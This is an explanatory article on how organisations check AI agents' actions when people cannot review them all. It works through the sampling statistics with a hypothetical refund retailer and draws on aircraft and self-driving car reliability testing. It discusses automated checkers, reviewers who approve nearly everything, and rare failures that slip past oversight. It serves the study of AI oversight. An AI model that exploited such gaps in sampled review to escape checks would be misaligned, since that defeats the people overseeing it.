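# How organisations check and price the actions of AI agents when people cannot review them all

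## Why can organisations not check everything their AI agents do?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a bill, deleting a file, sending an email or putting new software into service, rather than only producing text. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, and businesses are now also trying them in customer service, sales and finance. Agents work quickly and many can run at once, so they take more actions than the people responsible for them have time to review. Organisations cope by reviewing a sample, using software to check the rest, restricting what the agents may do, and paying for or insuring against the mistakes that get through. These methods give different kinds of assurance, and their costs vary widely.

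A hypothetical retailer's AI agents decide 1,000,000 refund requests a month. Its staff can read 3,000 of those decisions (0.3%), and the rest go out unread. Reading one decision costs $5, so reading them all would cost $5 million a month and require about 333 times as many staff. An automated check costs one cent per decision, or $10,000 a month for all of them.

An ordinary error, such as refunding a jacket that the customer wore for a year, costs this retailer $50. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the retailer loses $500,000 a month to 10,000 errors. Reviewing every decision would cost ten times that, so the retailer wouldn't do it even if it could find enough reviewers. This calculation leaves out rare disasters, which account for most of the difficulty.

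Some terms, with the retailer's numbers. The 1%, 90% and 2% are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One step by an agent that changes something outside it; the unit that people count, check and price | One refund decision |
| Error rate | The share of all actions that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices | 1%, or 10,000 wrong decisions a month |
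| Catch rate | The share of wrong actions that a checker flags | A checker with a 90% catch rate flags 9,000 of them |
| Miss rate | The remainder of the wrong actions | 10%, or 1,000 wrong decisions that pass |
| False-alarm rate | The share of correct actions that a checker wrongly flags | 2% of 990,000, or 19,800 sound decisions |
| Severe failure | A rare wrong action whose cost is far above that of an ordinary error | $1,000,000, as much as 20,000 ordinary errors |

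The words "whether or not anyone notices" matter because the retailer never observes its error rate directly. Customers will probably complain if the agent wrongly refuses them a refund but keep quiet if it pays them by mistake, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors.

The automated checker in the table flags 28,800 decisions a month, of which 9,000 are wrong and 19,800 are false alarms. Staff can read only 3,000, so although the checker is cheap and right about most decisions, it produces nearly ten times as many flags as they can review.

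### How much work agents now do

One way to measure the size of an AI agent's work is by how long it would take a person. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its list in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. In November METR added far longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are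 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published with that update, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

The exact number of hours is somewhat uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth trend is more reliable, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

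The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent spends on it. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. An agent may therefore take only a few hours over a task that would fill a person's working day. If the task is right at the horizon, the reviewer has about an even chance of receiving a correct result.

Ordinary users also give agents long tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, over 70% of Codex users gave the coding agent a task that would take a person more than an hour.

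Agents also run for longer without anyone stepping in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve each command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans. In this mode, an automated checker judges each command and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes on Anthropic's own site that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The increase came about because Anthropic largely stopped asking users for approval, so it doesn't measure the model's ability. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed, at the self-driving company Nuro, keeps three or four sessions going in parallel. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished sets of code changes in the morning.

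Most agent work is still brief and fairly harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches had grown, with the top 0.1% going from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. In a sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents, only 0.8% looked irreversible.

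On a volume of a million, 0.8% is 8,000, well over twice what the retailer's staff can read. The figure is rough, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the data and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Some tools only look things up, which changes nothing outside the agent, so the irreversible share is presumably higher among actions that do change something.

### Why checking does not speed up with doing

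At $30 an hour, $5 pays for about ten minutes of a reviewer's time. In those ten minutes, the retailer's reviewer opens the order, looks at the customer's photograph of the torn jacket, reads the messages and finds the refund policy that applied on the day. The agent went through the same material in seconds, but its speed saves the reviewer very little time, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary is checking only the summary, not the case itself. Next year's model will be faster, but the reviewer will still need about ten minutes.

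The software researcher Martin Monperrus calls this a bandwidth mismatch. A competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, which a colleague can keep up with reading, but a language model writes that much in seconds. An AI system can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs for one. In his account, reviewers burn out, cut corners and eventually approve whatever arrives. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that AI has to do the checking.

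The diagnosis seems right, but the argument does not fully support the conclusion because it assumes that a checker must look at everything. A checker with limited capacity can still learn a lot about the whole from a well-chosen part. People disagree about whether AI checkers are any good, but that is a separate question.

Besides time, some checks require a person who could have done the work themselves, and such people are scarce and take years to train. Other checks can't be completed until the effects of a decision appear. If the retailer's agents are slightly too generous with one type of claim, the retailer may not find out until organised fraudsters discover it some months later, and faster computers would not shorten that wait. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the AI economy on the idea that computing power keeps lowering the cost of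 automating a task, while human time and slow feedback keep the cost of verifying the result high.

An organisation can hire more reviewers, but doubling the number of reviews roughly doubles the wage bill, while increasing the agents' output costs only the extra computing.

Software, where agents have been in heavy use longest, shows signs of the strain. In the same Anthropic study, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that under the old default, users faced dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day and approved 97% of the requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so approving them could have been right. But users rejected 39%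 of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that people do push back when a single decision covers a whole piece of work. Anthropic had a product change to justify when it published these numbers, so they need some caution.

Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives figures from records of 22,000 developers that the firm Faros AI collected over two years. The median time that code changes spent in review rose by 441.5%, and merges with no review rose by 31.3%, while the number of tasks completed rose by 34%. Time in review may include time waiting for a reviewer, and the blog is a second-hand source whose publisher has a product to sell. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the same number of reviewers had more work to check, because changes would wait longer and more people would merge without review.

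### Cheap checks and dear checks

The effort needed to check a task depends far more on the kind of task than on how much work went into doing it. For example, at the end of each day, the money that left the retailer's account must equal the sum of the refunds its agents approved. A program can add up and compare the two amounts in a moment, whether ten clerks or ten thousand agents made the decisions, and it needs no information about how they reached them.

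Hiring decisions are harder to check. Suppose an agent sorts 400 job applications and rejects 390. To check a single rejection, someone who knows the job has to read the application and judge it, and a second person might well disagree. To find out whether the remaining ten were good choices, the firm has to hire some of them and wait perhaps a year. It will never find out how the 390 would have done, because it never sees them work.

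Comparing two database entries can show whether a refund exceeds the price paid or was requested after the deadline. But deciding whether a jacket was torn when it arrived requires judging a photograph and the customer's honesty.

This difference has shaped where people use AI. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first products to spread widely were in areas where a person can judge the output within seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. It also shapes what AI is good at, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a program can score the attempts. Newsroom America describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

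Agents may not stay on tasks that are easy to check. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into deploying them on longer and more consequential tasks, whether or not anyone checks the work. The overnight work at Nuro is easy to check because agents there try to improve a measured score. But a retailer that automates refunds already has agents judging claims about torn jackets as well as applying deadlines.

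### Older versions of the problem

Organisations were judging work from samples long before AI. Factories accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a few dozen pieces, partly to save labour and partly because some tests destroy the piece, as striking a match does. Auditors give an opinion on a company's accounts after testing a selection of its transactions against invoices and bank records. Agents complicate sampling because the volume of work can jump a hundredfold without anyone being hired, and because the agent can change overnight when a supplier updates the model, so last month's sample came from a system that is no longer in use.

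### Four things that "verified" can mean

A supplier that offers the retailer "verified" refund decisions might be promising any of four things, and the retailer could get one without the others.

The most natural interpretation is that someone read this particular decision and found nothing wrong with it. Reviewers can read at most 3,000 decisions a month. The reliability of their review depends on the share of errors they catch. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors still passes three of every ten wrong decisions.

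Staff can also estimate the average error rate from a random sample, in which chance alone picks the decisions and each has a known probability of selection. Suppose they draw 3,000 decisions from the million, find 30 wrong ones, and infer that about 1% of the million are wrong. If the estimate is right, it applies to the 997,000 unread decisions as a group. A customer whose refund decision nobody read learns only the odds that it was wrong, and the roughly 9,970 errors among the unread decisions remain uncorrected.

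Another option is to prove that the system has a stated property. An engineer can build the payment system to reject any refund above the purchase price, then prove that no payment can bypass that rule. The proof covers all million decisions, and next month's too if the system stays the same. But it covers only that property, so the system could still pay a full refund for a jacket that was never torn.

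Lastly, somebody may have agreed to pay if the decision is wrong. A warranty or an insurance policy might cover the $50 errors, and perhaps the $1,000,000 ones. Such a promise is some evidence about the agent's reliability, because a company that stands to lose money has a reason to find out the error rate first. But the company may have found a high error rate and charged for it, or excluded severe failures in the terms. The promise also doesn't correct the decision. The retailer gets its $50 back, but a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused is still out of pocket.

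## What does a random sample of actions prove?

Suppose the retailer's staff pick 3,000 of the month's 1,000,000 refund decisions at random, read every one and find nothing wrong. The agents may still be making mistakes, because a sample of this size will often contain none if mistakes are rare, but almost never if they are common. A few lines of algebra show how high the error rate could plausibly be.

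### The rule of three

Call the true error rate p. One randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians stop believing in luck when its probability drops below 5%. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample is therefore the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

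This is the rule of three. The retailer's staff checked 3,000 decisions and found no errors, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong decisions among the million. At $50 each, these would cost $50,000 a month, which the retailer could probably tolerate if none of them is a $1,000,000 failure. If the staff find one error instead of none, the upper bound rises to about 1,580 wrong decisions.

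Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 60 complication-free operations can say only that the complication rate is probably below 5%. The paper recommends the rule for samples above 30. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. This happens when people read the upper bound as an estimate.

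The 95% means that if the true error rate were 0.1%, only one in twenty random samples of 3,000 actions would contain no errors. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agents made fewer than 1,000 errors this month, because that probability also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe about the agents before checking the sample.

### When the sample contains errors

Usually the staff will find some errors. Thirty errors in 3,000 reads give an estimated error rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, the chance of finding 30 or more errors would be 1 in 40. The chance of finding 30 or fewer would be the same if the true rate were at the top. For the retailer, the interval means 7,000 to 14,000 wrong decisions a month, costing $350,000 to $700,000. The reading costs $15,000. A sample of this size is precise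 enough to set a budget, but it will not reliably show whether the agents have improved since last month unless the error rate has changed by about half a percentage point.

The staff have read only 0.3% of the decisions, but that share hardly affects the precision of their estimate. For a given error rate, each random draw has the same chance of turning up an error whether it comes from ten thousand decisions or ten million. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the variance of such an estimate (the square of its typical error). The size of the population, N, enters the formula only through the factor 1 − n/N, where n is the number of decisions read. That factor is 0.997 for 3,000 reads out of a million and 0.7 for 3,000 out of 10,000. With the same number of reads, a share a hundred times larger narrows the margin of error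 only from 0.36 to 0.30 percentage points.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of reads, so halving it takes four times as many reads. That means 12,000 reads, or $60,000 a month.

A policy such as "check 0.3% of everything" is therefore a poor one. In a small new service with 10,000 decisions, reviewers would read only 30, and finding no errors in those 30 would still be compatible with a 10% error rate. High volume matters in one respect, because the rule of three limits the error rate rather than the number of errors. If refund requests grow tenfold, 3,000 reads with no errors still give an upper bound of 0.1%, but that now allows up to 10,000 wrong decisions.

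### Passing or failing a batch

Sometimes the retailer only has to decide whether to let a batch of refunds go out, and doesn't need an estimate. Factories have a standard method for this called acceptance sampling. Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories had the idea to pick some items at random, check them, and use the result to decide what happens to the whole lot. He and his colleague Harry Romig developed tables for the method in the early 1930s and published them in 1940 (Vandenbemden, 2024). The US military then used it on bullets during the Second World War (NIST, *What is Acceptance Sampling?*).

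A plan of this kind needs two numbers. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls them n, the number of items to sample, and c, the largest number of bad items the sample can contain if the batch is to be accepted. Suppose the retailer reads 300 decisions from each batch and accepts the batch if it finds three errors or fewer.

| True error rate in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99% |
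| 0.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 3% | 2% |

The plan is good at telling very good batches from very bad ones, but it is less reliable across the wide range of error rates in between. With 3,000 reads a month, the staff can judge ten batches of 100,000 decisions, each covering about three days. If the agents' error rate stays at 1% all month, three or four of the ten will probably fail. A manager who saw one batch fail and the next one pass might well credit whatever the engineers did in between, even though the error rate had not changed.

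A stricter plan would reject more good batches. If the retailer accepted a batch only when all 300 sampled decisions were right, it would accept only 5% of batches with a 1% error rate, but it would also reject 59% of batches with a 0.3% error rate. Quality engineers call the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. If the number of decisions checked stays the same, lowering one risk raises the other.

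A factory can keep a batch of bullets in the warehouse until the inspectors finish, but a refund is hard to get back once it has reached a customer's account. The retailer would have to hold refunds for about three days, or else stop the agents when a batch fails and look for the cause. Reading all 100,000 decisions in a failed batch would cost $500,000, far more than the errors in it.

### Checking some decisions more than others

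So far every decision has had the same chance of selection, but the retailer knows some ways in which decisions differ. For instance, claims about torn jackets are harder to judge than missed deadlines.

In stratified sampling, the staff divide the decisions into groups (strata), draw a random sample from each, and weight each group's result by its share of the total. Suppose 900,000 of the decisions are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100,000 are damage claims, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is again 1%. A proportional sample would contain 2,700 routine decisions and 300 damage claims. Sampling 2,200 routine decisions and 800 damage claims instead makes the typical error of the overall estimate about 12% smaller. It also gives a much more precise estimate of the error rate among damage claims, which contain more than half of the errors.

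The weighting is essential. The staff would expect to find about 11 errors in the 2,200 routine decisions and 44 in the 800 damage claims. Dividing those 55 errors by 3,000 without weighting would give an error rate of 1.8%, nearly double the true one.

Dividing a sample badly among groups can give a worse estimate than not dividing it at all. Choi and colleagues took GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for AI models, and grouped them by the model's own confidence scores. They knew the right answers but simulated an auditor who could get only 200 labels, meaning verdicts from a person on whether an answer is right. They repeated each simulated audit 5,000 times. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when the auditor split the labels equally among the groups, and 2.46 points when the split was in proportion to each group's size.

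A random sample of 200, with no groups, would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Stratifying in proportion to group size therefore reduced the error a little, while stratifying equally increased it a lot. Most of the answers fell in the high-confidence groups, so equal allocation put most of the labels in small groups that barely affected the total and left very few for the large ones.

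The best possible allocation, which also accounts for how mixed each group is, reached 2.41 points, a tiny gain over proportional allocation. Auditors couldn't use it in practice because it requires knowing the error rates in advance. Where groups differ more, as with the damage claims, Choi and colleagues describe a workable substitute in which the auditor first reads about ten items from every group, then uses the results to decide where the remaining reads should go. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, because they only sort the answers into groups, and the items to read are chosen at random within each group.

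Financial auditors often sample in proportion to money, which International Standard on Auditing 530 calls value-weighted selection. Suppose the month's approved refunds add up to $60 million. The auditor numbers the dollars from 1 to 60 million, picks a random starting point, takes every 20,000th dollar and reads the refund that contains it, for a total of 3,000 reads. A $40 shirt has a 0.2% chance of selection, a $600 coat has a 3% chance, and a refund of $20,000 or more is certain to be selected. If all 3,000 are correct, the rule of three can be applied to dollars, and it gives an upper limit of about $60,000 refunded wrongly.

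Weighting the sample by dollars refunded is an efficient way to look for overpayments. But the auditor will never select a refund request that the agent wrongly refused, because no money was paid. To find those errors, a retailer would have to weight by the amount claimed or draw a separate sample of refusals.

### Looking at the results too early

The staff will probably look at the numbers before the end of the month. They read about 100 decisions a day, somebody keeps a running total, and a manager may want to stop once the interval looks good enough.

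An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the manager looks at the results once, at a time fixed in advance. Each further look adds another chance to miss. With ten evenly spaced looks at a growing sample, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses is about 19%. The problem is worse if she stops at the first result she likes, because that result is more likely to come from a lucky streak.

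Anytime-valid intervals solve the problem with a stronger guarantee. With 95% probability, every interval from the first check to the last contains the true rate, so people can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

One way to build such an interval is with imaginary bets. Each possible error rate is assigned a gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on the result of each check at odds that would be fair if that rate were the true one. At fair odds, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, however long the gambler plays. So if a gambler reaches $20, the staff rule out that gambler's error rate. The remaining rates make up the interval.

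The rule of three is the special case in which a gambler stakes everything, every time, on the next decision being correct. After n correct decisions the gambler has 1/(1 − p)^n dollars, which reaches $20 exactly when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05. The staff can therefore safely recompute 3/n every day as long as no error has turned up. The first error bankrupts this gambler, so practical methods stake only part of the money on each check, which makes the interval wider.

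*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a stream of 10,000 items, of which people labelled about 2,000. At the end, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 percentage points wide, compared with 3.4 for an interval designed for a single look at the end. Width falls with the square root of the number of labels, so being free to stop at any moment lost roughly as much precision as discarding three-fifths of the labels. A retailer that reports once a month has no reason to accept that loss, but one that wants to be able to shut down a failing agent on day four probably does.

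Gao and colleagues' method reduces the number of human labels needed by choosing more carefully what people read. AI models first score every item. The software then gives each item a probability of human review, which is higher where past labels suggest that the person's verdict is hard to predict. Every item has some chance of review, and items that are less likely to be chosen count for more in the estimate when they are. On 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

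In the simulations, sending people the items on which the AI models disagreed with one another worked markedly worse than choosing items with equal probability. If the AI scores are poor, the method requires more labels, but its intervals remain valid because the items are selected at random.

### Two published audits

Researchers who build with AI agents now often report a small check of the agents' work. The same arithmetic shows how much these checks prove.

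In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents reviewed experiments on how well people and AI work together, extracting results from 420 papers. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked a random 30 of those papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule of three, up to 10% of the papers, or about 40, could still contain such a mistake.

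The safer sample size is 30, the number of papers drawn, because mistakes are likely to cluster within papers. An agent that misreads the columns of a table will get every result from that table wrong. The review has 1,955 results in all, so the sample probably held about 140, but using that count would give 3/140, or about 2%, which is too low if mistakes cluster. The check is also weaker if an AI did it, since an AI auditor may miss the same mistakes as the extracting agent. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe their own reading of 30 papers at each stage as a sanity check.

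Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, used AI to build test environments that expose the failures of other agents. They checked 20 random environments by hand and found one with a wrong expected answer. That is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. When they also counted environments with ambiguous instructions about the output format, such as instructions that omitted a requirement for exact spacing, six of the 20 were faulty, or 30%, with an interval of 12% to 54%. The retailer's staff would similarly need to decide, before they start reading, whether a correct refund with a confusing explanation counts as an error.

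The first system had no errors and the second had 5%, but this doesn't show that the first is more accurate. A system that made mistakes in 5% of papers would still show no errors in a check of 30 papers about one time in five. Neither audit is careless by the standards of the field, but samples of 20 or 30 can only rule out very bad performance.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Everything above depends on choosing the sample at random. Choi and colleagues show that the labels establish almost nothing otherwise. If the staff read 3,000 decisions that someone picked by hand and find them all correct, the error rate among the full million could be anything from zero to 99.7%. Reading the complaints, the largest refunds or the first 3,000 decisions of the month may help to find errors, but it doesn't give the overall error rate. The sample should also be drawn after the agent has decided, so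 that neither the agent nor a fraudster can tell which cases a person will read.

A random sample can be valid even when the errors are not random. Suppose a software fault wrongly approves 5,000 refunds in one afternoon. A random sample of the whole month's decisions still gives a valid interval for that month's error rate, because the randomness comes from how the sample is drawn. Reading 3,000 decisions from one randomly chosen afternoon would not, because the error rate may differ from one afternoon to another.

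The calculations also assume that the checker is always right. If the staff notice only 70% of the errors they read, a clean sample of 3,000 provides about as much evidence as 2,100 decisions checked perfectly, and the upper bound rises from 1,000 wrong decisions to about 1,430. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when a trial reports none. False alarms have the opposite effect, making errors seem more common than they are. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reader who wrongly objects to 1% of the sound ones will report about as many false errors as real ones. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for both missed errors and false alarms if the reader's error rates are known. But those rates are also estimated from a sample, and reading more refund decisions will not remove the uncertainty in them.

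Finally, a sample's result applies only to the system that produced it. The retailer can apply September's result to October only if the agents, the customers and the refund policy have stayed the same. After a model update, the staff have to start counting again. One day's 100 reads with no errors give an upper bound of 3%, or 30,000 wrong decisions a month. If the supplier updates the model every two weeks, the staff can read only about 1,500 decisions from each version, so their upper bound never falls below 0.2%, even if they find no errors.

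## Why does sampling miss rare, severe failures?

A sample of 3,000 decisions is enough to measure the retailer's ordinary errors because about 10,000 of these errors occur each month. Severe failures are far rarer. Suppose ten of the million decisions are severe failures that cost $1 million each. Together they cost $10 million, twenty times as much as all the ordinary errors. The staff read 0.3% of decisions, so they have a 0.3% chance of reading any given severe failure and about a 3% chance of reading at least one of the ten.

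If ten of a million decisions a month are severe failures, reviewers would have to read about 259,000 decisions for a 95% chance of reading at least one of the ten. That would cost $1.3 million a month and require 86 times as many staff, who would on average find only two or three of the failures.

If the retailer wants to show that severe failures are rarer than one in a million, by the rule of three it needs three million checks without a failure. These would cost $15 million and take the present staff 83 years. The usual 3,000 checks, if they find no failures, rule out only a rate above 1,000 severe failures a month. At that rate the retailer would lose $1 billion a month, which it would presumably notice without the reviewers.

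People usually notice severe failures, such as the loss of a million dollars. If they notice every one, three months without a severe failure is equivalent to three million clean checks. But the retailer has to run unproven agents for those three months to learn whether they are safe, and a clever fraud may take longer than that to discover. Engineers who build aircraft software and self-driving cars have argued over this problem for decades.

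### Testing software that must almost never fail

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A computer that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one test computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

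One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system is several hundred times safer than it is.

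Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered how likely a program is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failure, and an observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one month without a severe failure, the retailer would have an even chance of another such month and a 1 in 13 chance of a further year without one. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, a program must already have run a billion hours without one.

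Anyone who wants to claim more needs other evidence, such as the developer's track record, but this adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all nine previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it a 1 in 11 chance of failing in the tenth, far higher than one in a billion.

Fixing errors as they turn up is also limited, because the most frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. The retailer's staff will also find the common mistakes first, so a falling error rate is weak evidence about rare, severe failures.

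Computing has become much cheaper since then. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation now makes very long tests feasible, but they say that such tests depend more on whether the test setup and whatever judges the results can be trusted. The retailer could run its agents on three million simulated requests and check the results automatically for $30,000, but any severe failure that the automated checker missed would count as a success. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because what people can prove depends on the system and the evidence.

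### How far must a self-driving car drive?

The best-known version of the calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as for human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

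Crashes and injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test for them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, an email discussion of the study, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take about a million miles. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone. Thomas (2016) replied in the same discussion that this works only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. This method also assumes that a machine's crashes are no deadlier than a person's. For the retailer, the equivalent would be to infer the number of $1,000,000 failures from the number of $50 errors, and there is little reason to expect a stable ratio between them.

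Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or roughly 3 instead of 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes but weaker evidence about deaths alone, because Waymo's measure combines deaths with serious injuries. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the result may not apply to snowy country roads. Kalra and Paddock had argued that nobody could collect enough evidence before putting the cars on the road, and Waymo collected most of its evidence by running a taxi service.

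### Starting with some confidence

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has a simple, separately verified backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. For the other 10%, the method makes the pessimistic assumption that the car is only just worse than a human driver, since that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect.

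If the engineers start out 90% sure that the car is safe, the odds are 9 to 1. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 2.1. If p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the engineers' target rate, n miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^(n × (p − ε)). The engineers therefore need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If they start out only 10% sure, they need 476 million.

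The same formula works for refunds. If the retailer is 90% sure that severe failures are rarer than one in 100 million, it needs about 755,000 clean checks instead of three million. That is still 21 years of reading, and the retailer would need to separately justify being 90% sure, perhaps with a hard limit on what the agents can pay out.

Software updates can require more new testing than one would expect. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company then replaces its software. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because they had 90% confidence in the old version's design but have only 80% confidence that the new one is at least as good. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops a related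 method for cars that move to new conditions, and warns that reusing old evidence blindly leads to overconfidence but discarding it wastes expensive testing.

Past evidence also has to be detailed enough to show how a system failed. A car's safety monitor can brake when it doesn't need to, or fail to brake when it does. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the log records that the monitor failed but not which way, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

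A company can also ask for less proof at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft. Regulators first need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months of flying. If those months go well, they count as evidence for a larger fleet over the next six. The retailer could similarly start the agent on a small share of its refunds. After 100,000 decisions without a severe failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 91% chance that the next 10,000 will also have none, but only a 10% chance for the next 900,000.

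### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses on the road are much more common than crashes, so they can provide evidence sooner. The ratio of near misses to crashes is hard to keep stable, according to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), which makes it difficult to estimate crashes by assuming a fixed ratio. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko proposed using extreme value theory instead, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a set of data. Analysts measure how close each encounter came to a collision, for example in seconds, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to the point where the vehicles touch. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews recent studies that do this with measurements from drones, traffic cameras and self-driving cars.

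*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) tested such a model on data from Waymo's sensors. The model predicted too many of the closest near misses and too few of the milder ones. The comparison did not include actual collisions, which the method is meant to predict.

The method makes sense for cars because the distance between them shrinks continuously until they collide. Software often has no comparable measure. For example, an agent that refunds $50 too much is no closer to emailing the customer database to a stranger. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than because some measurable stress gets too high.

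### Forecasting from test queries

A language model's probability of giving a bad answer does vary smoothly. The same query can get different answers on different tries, so a query that has only produced harmless answers may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each test query, tracks how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases, and projects it to the number the model will face in use.

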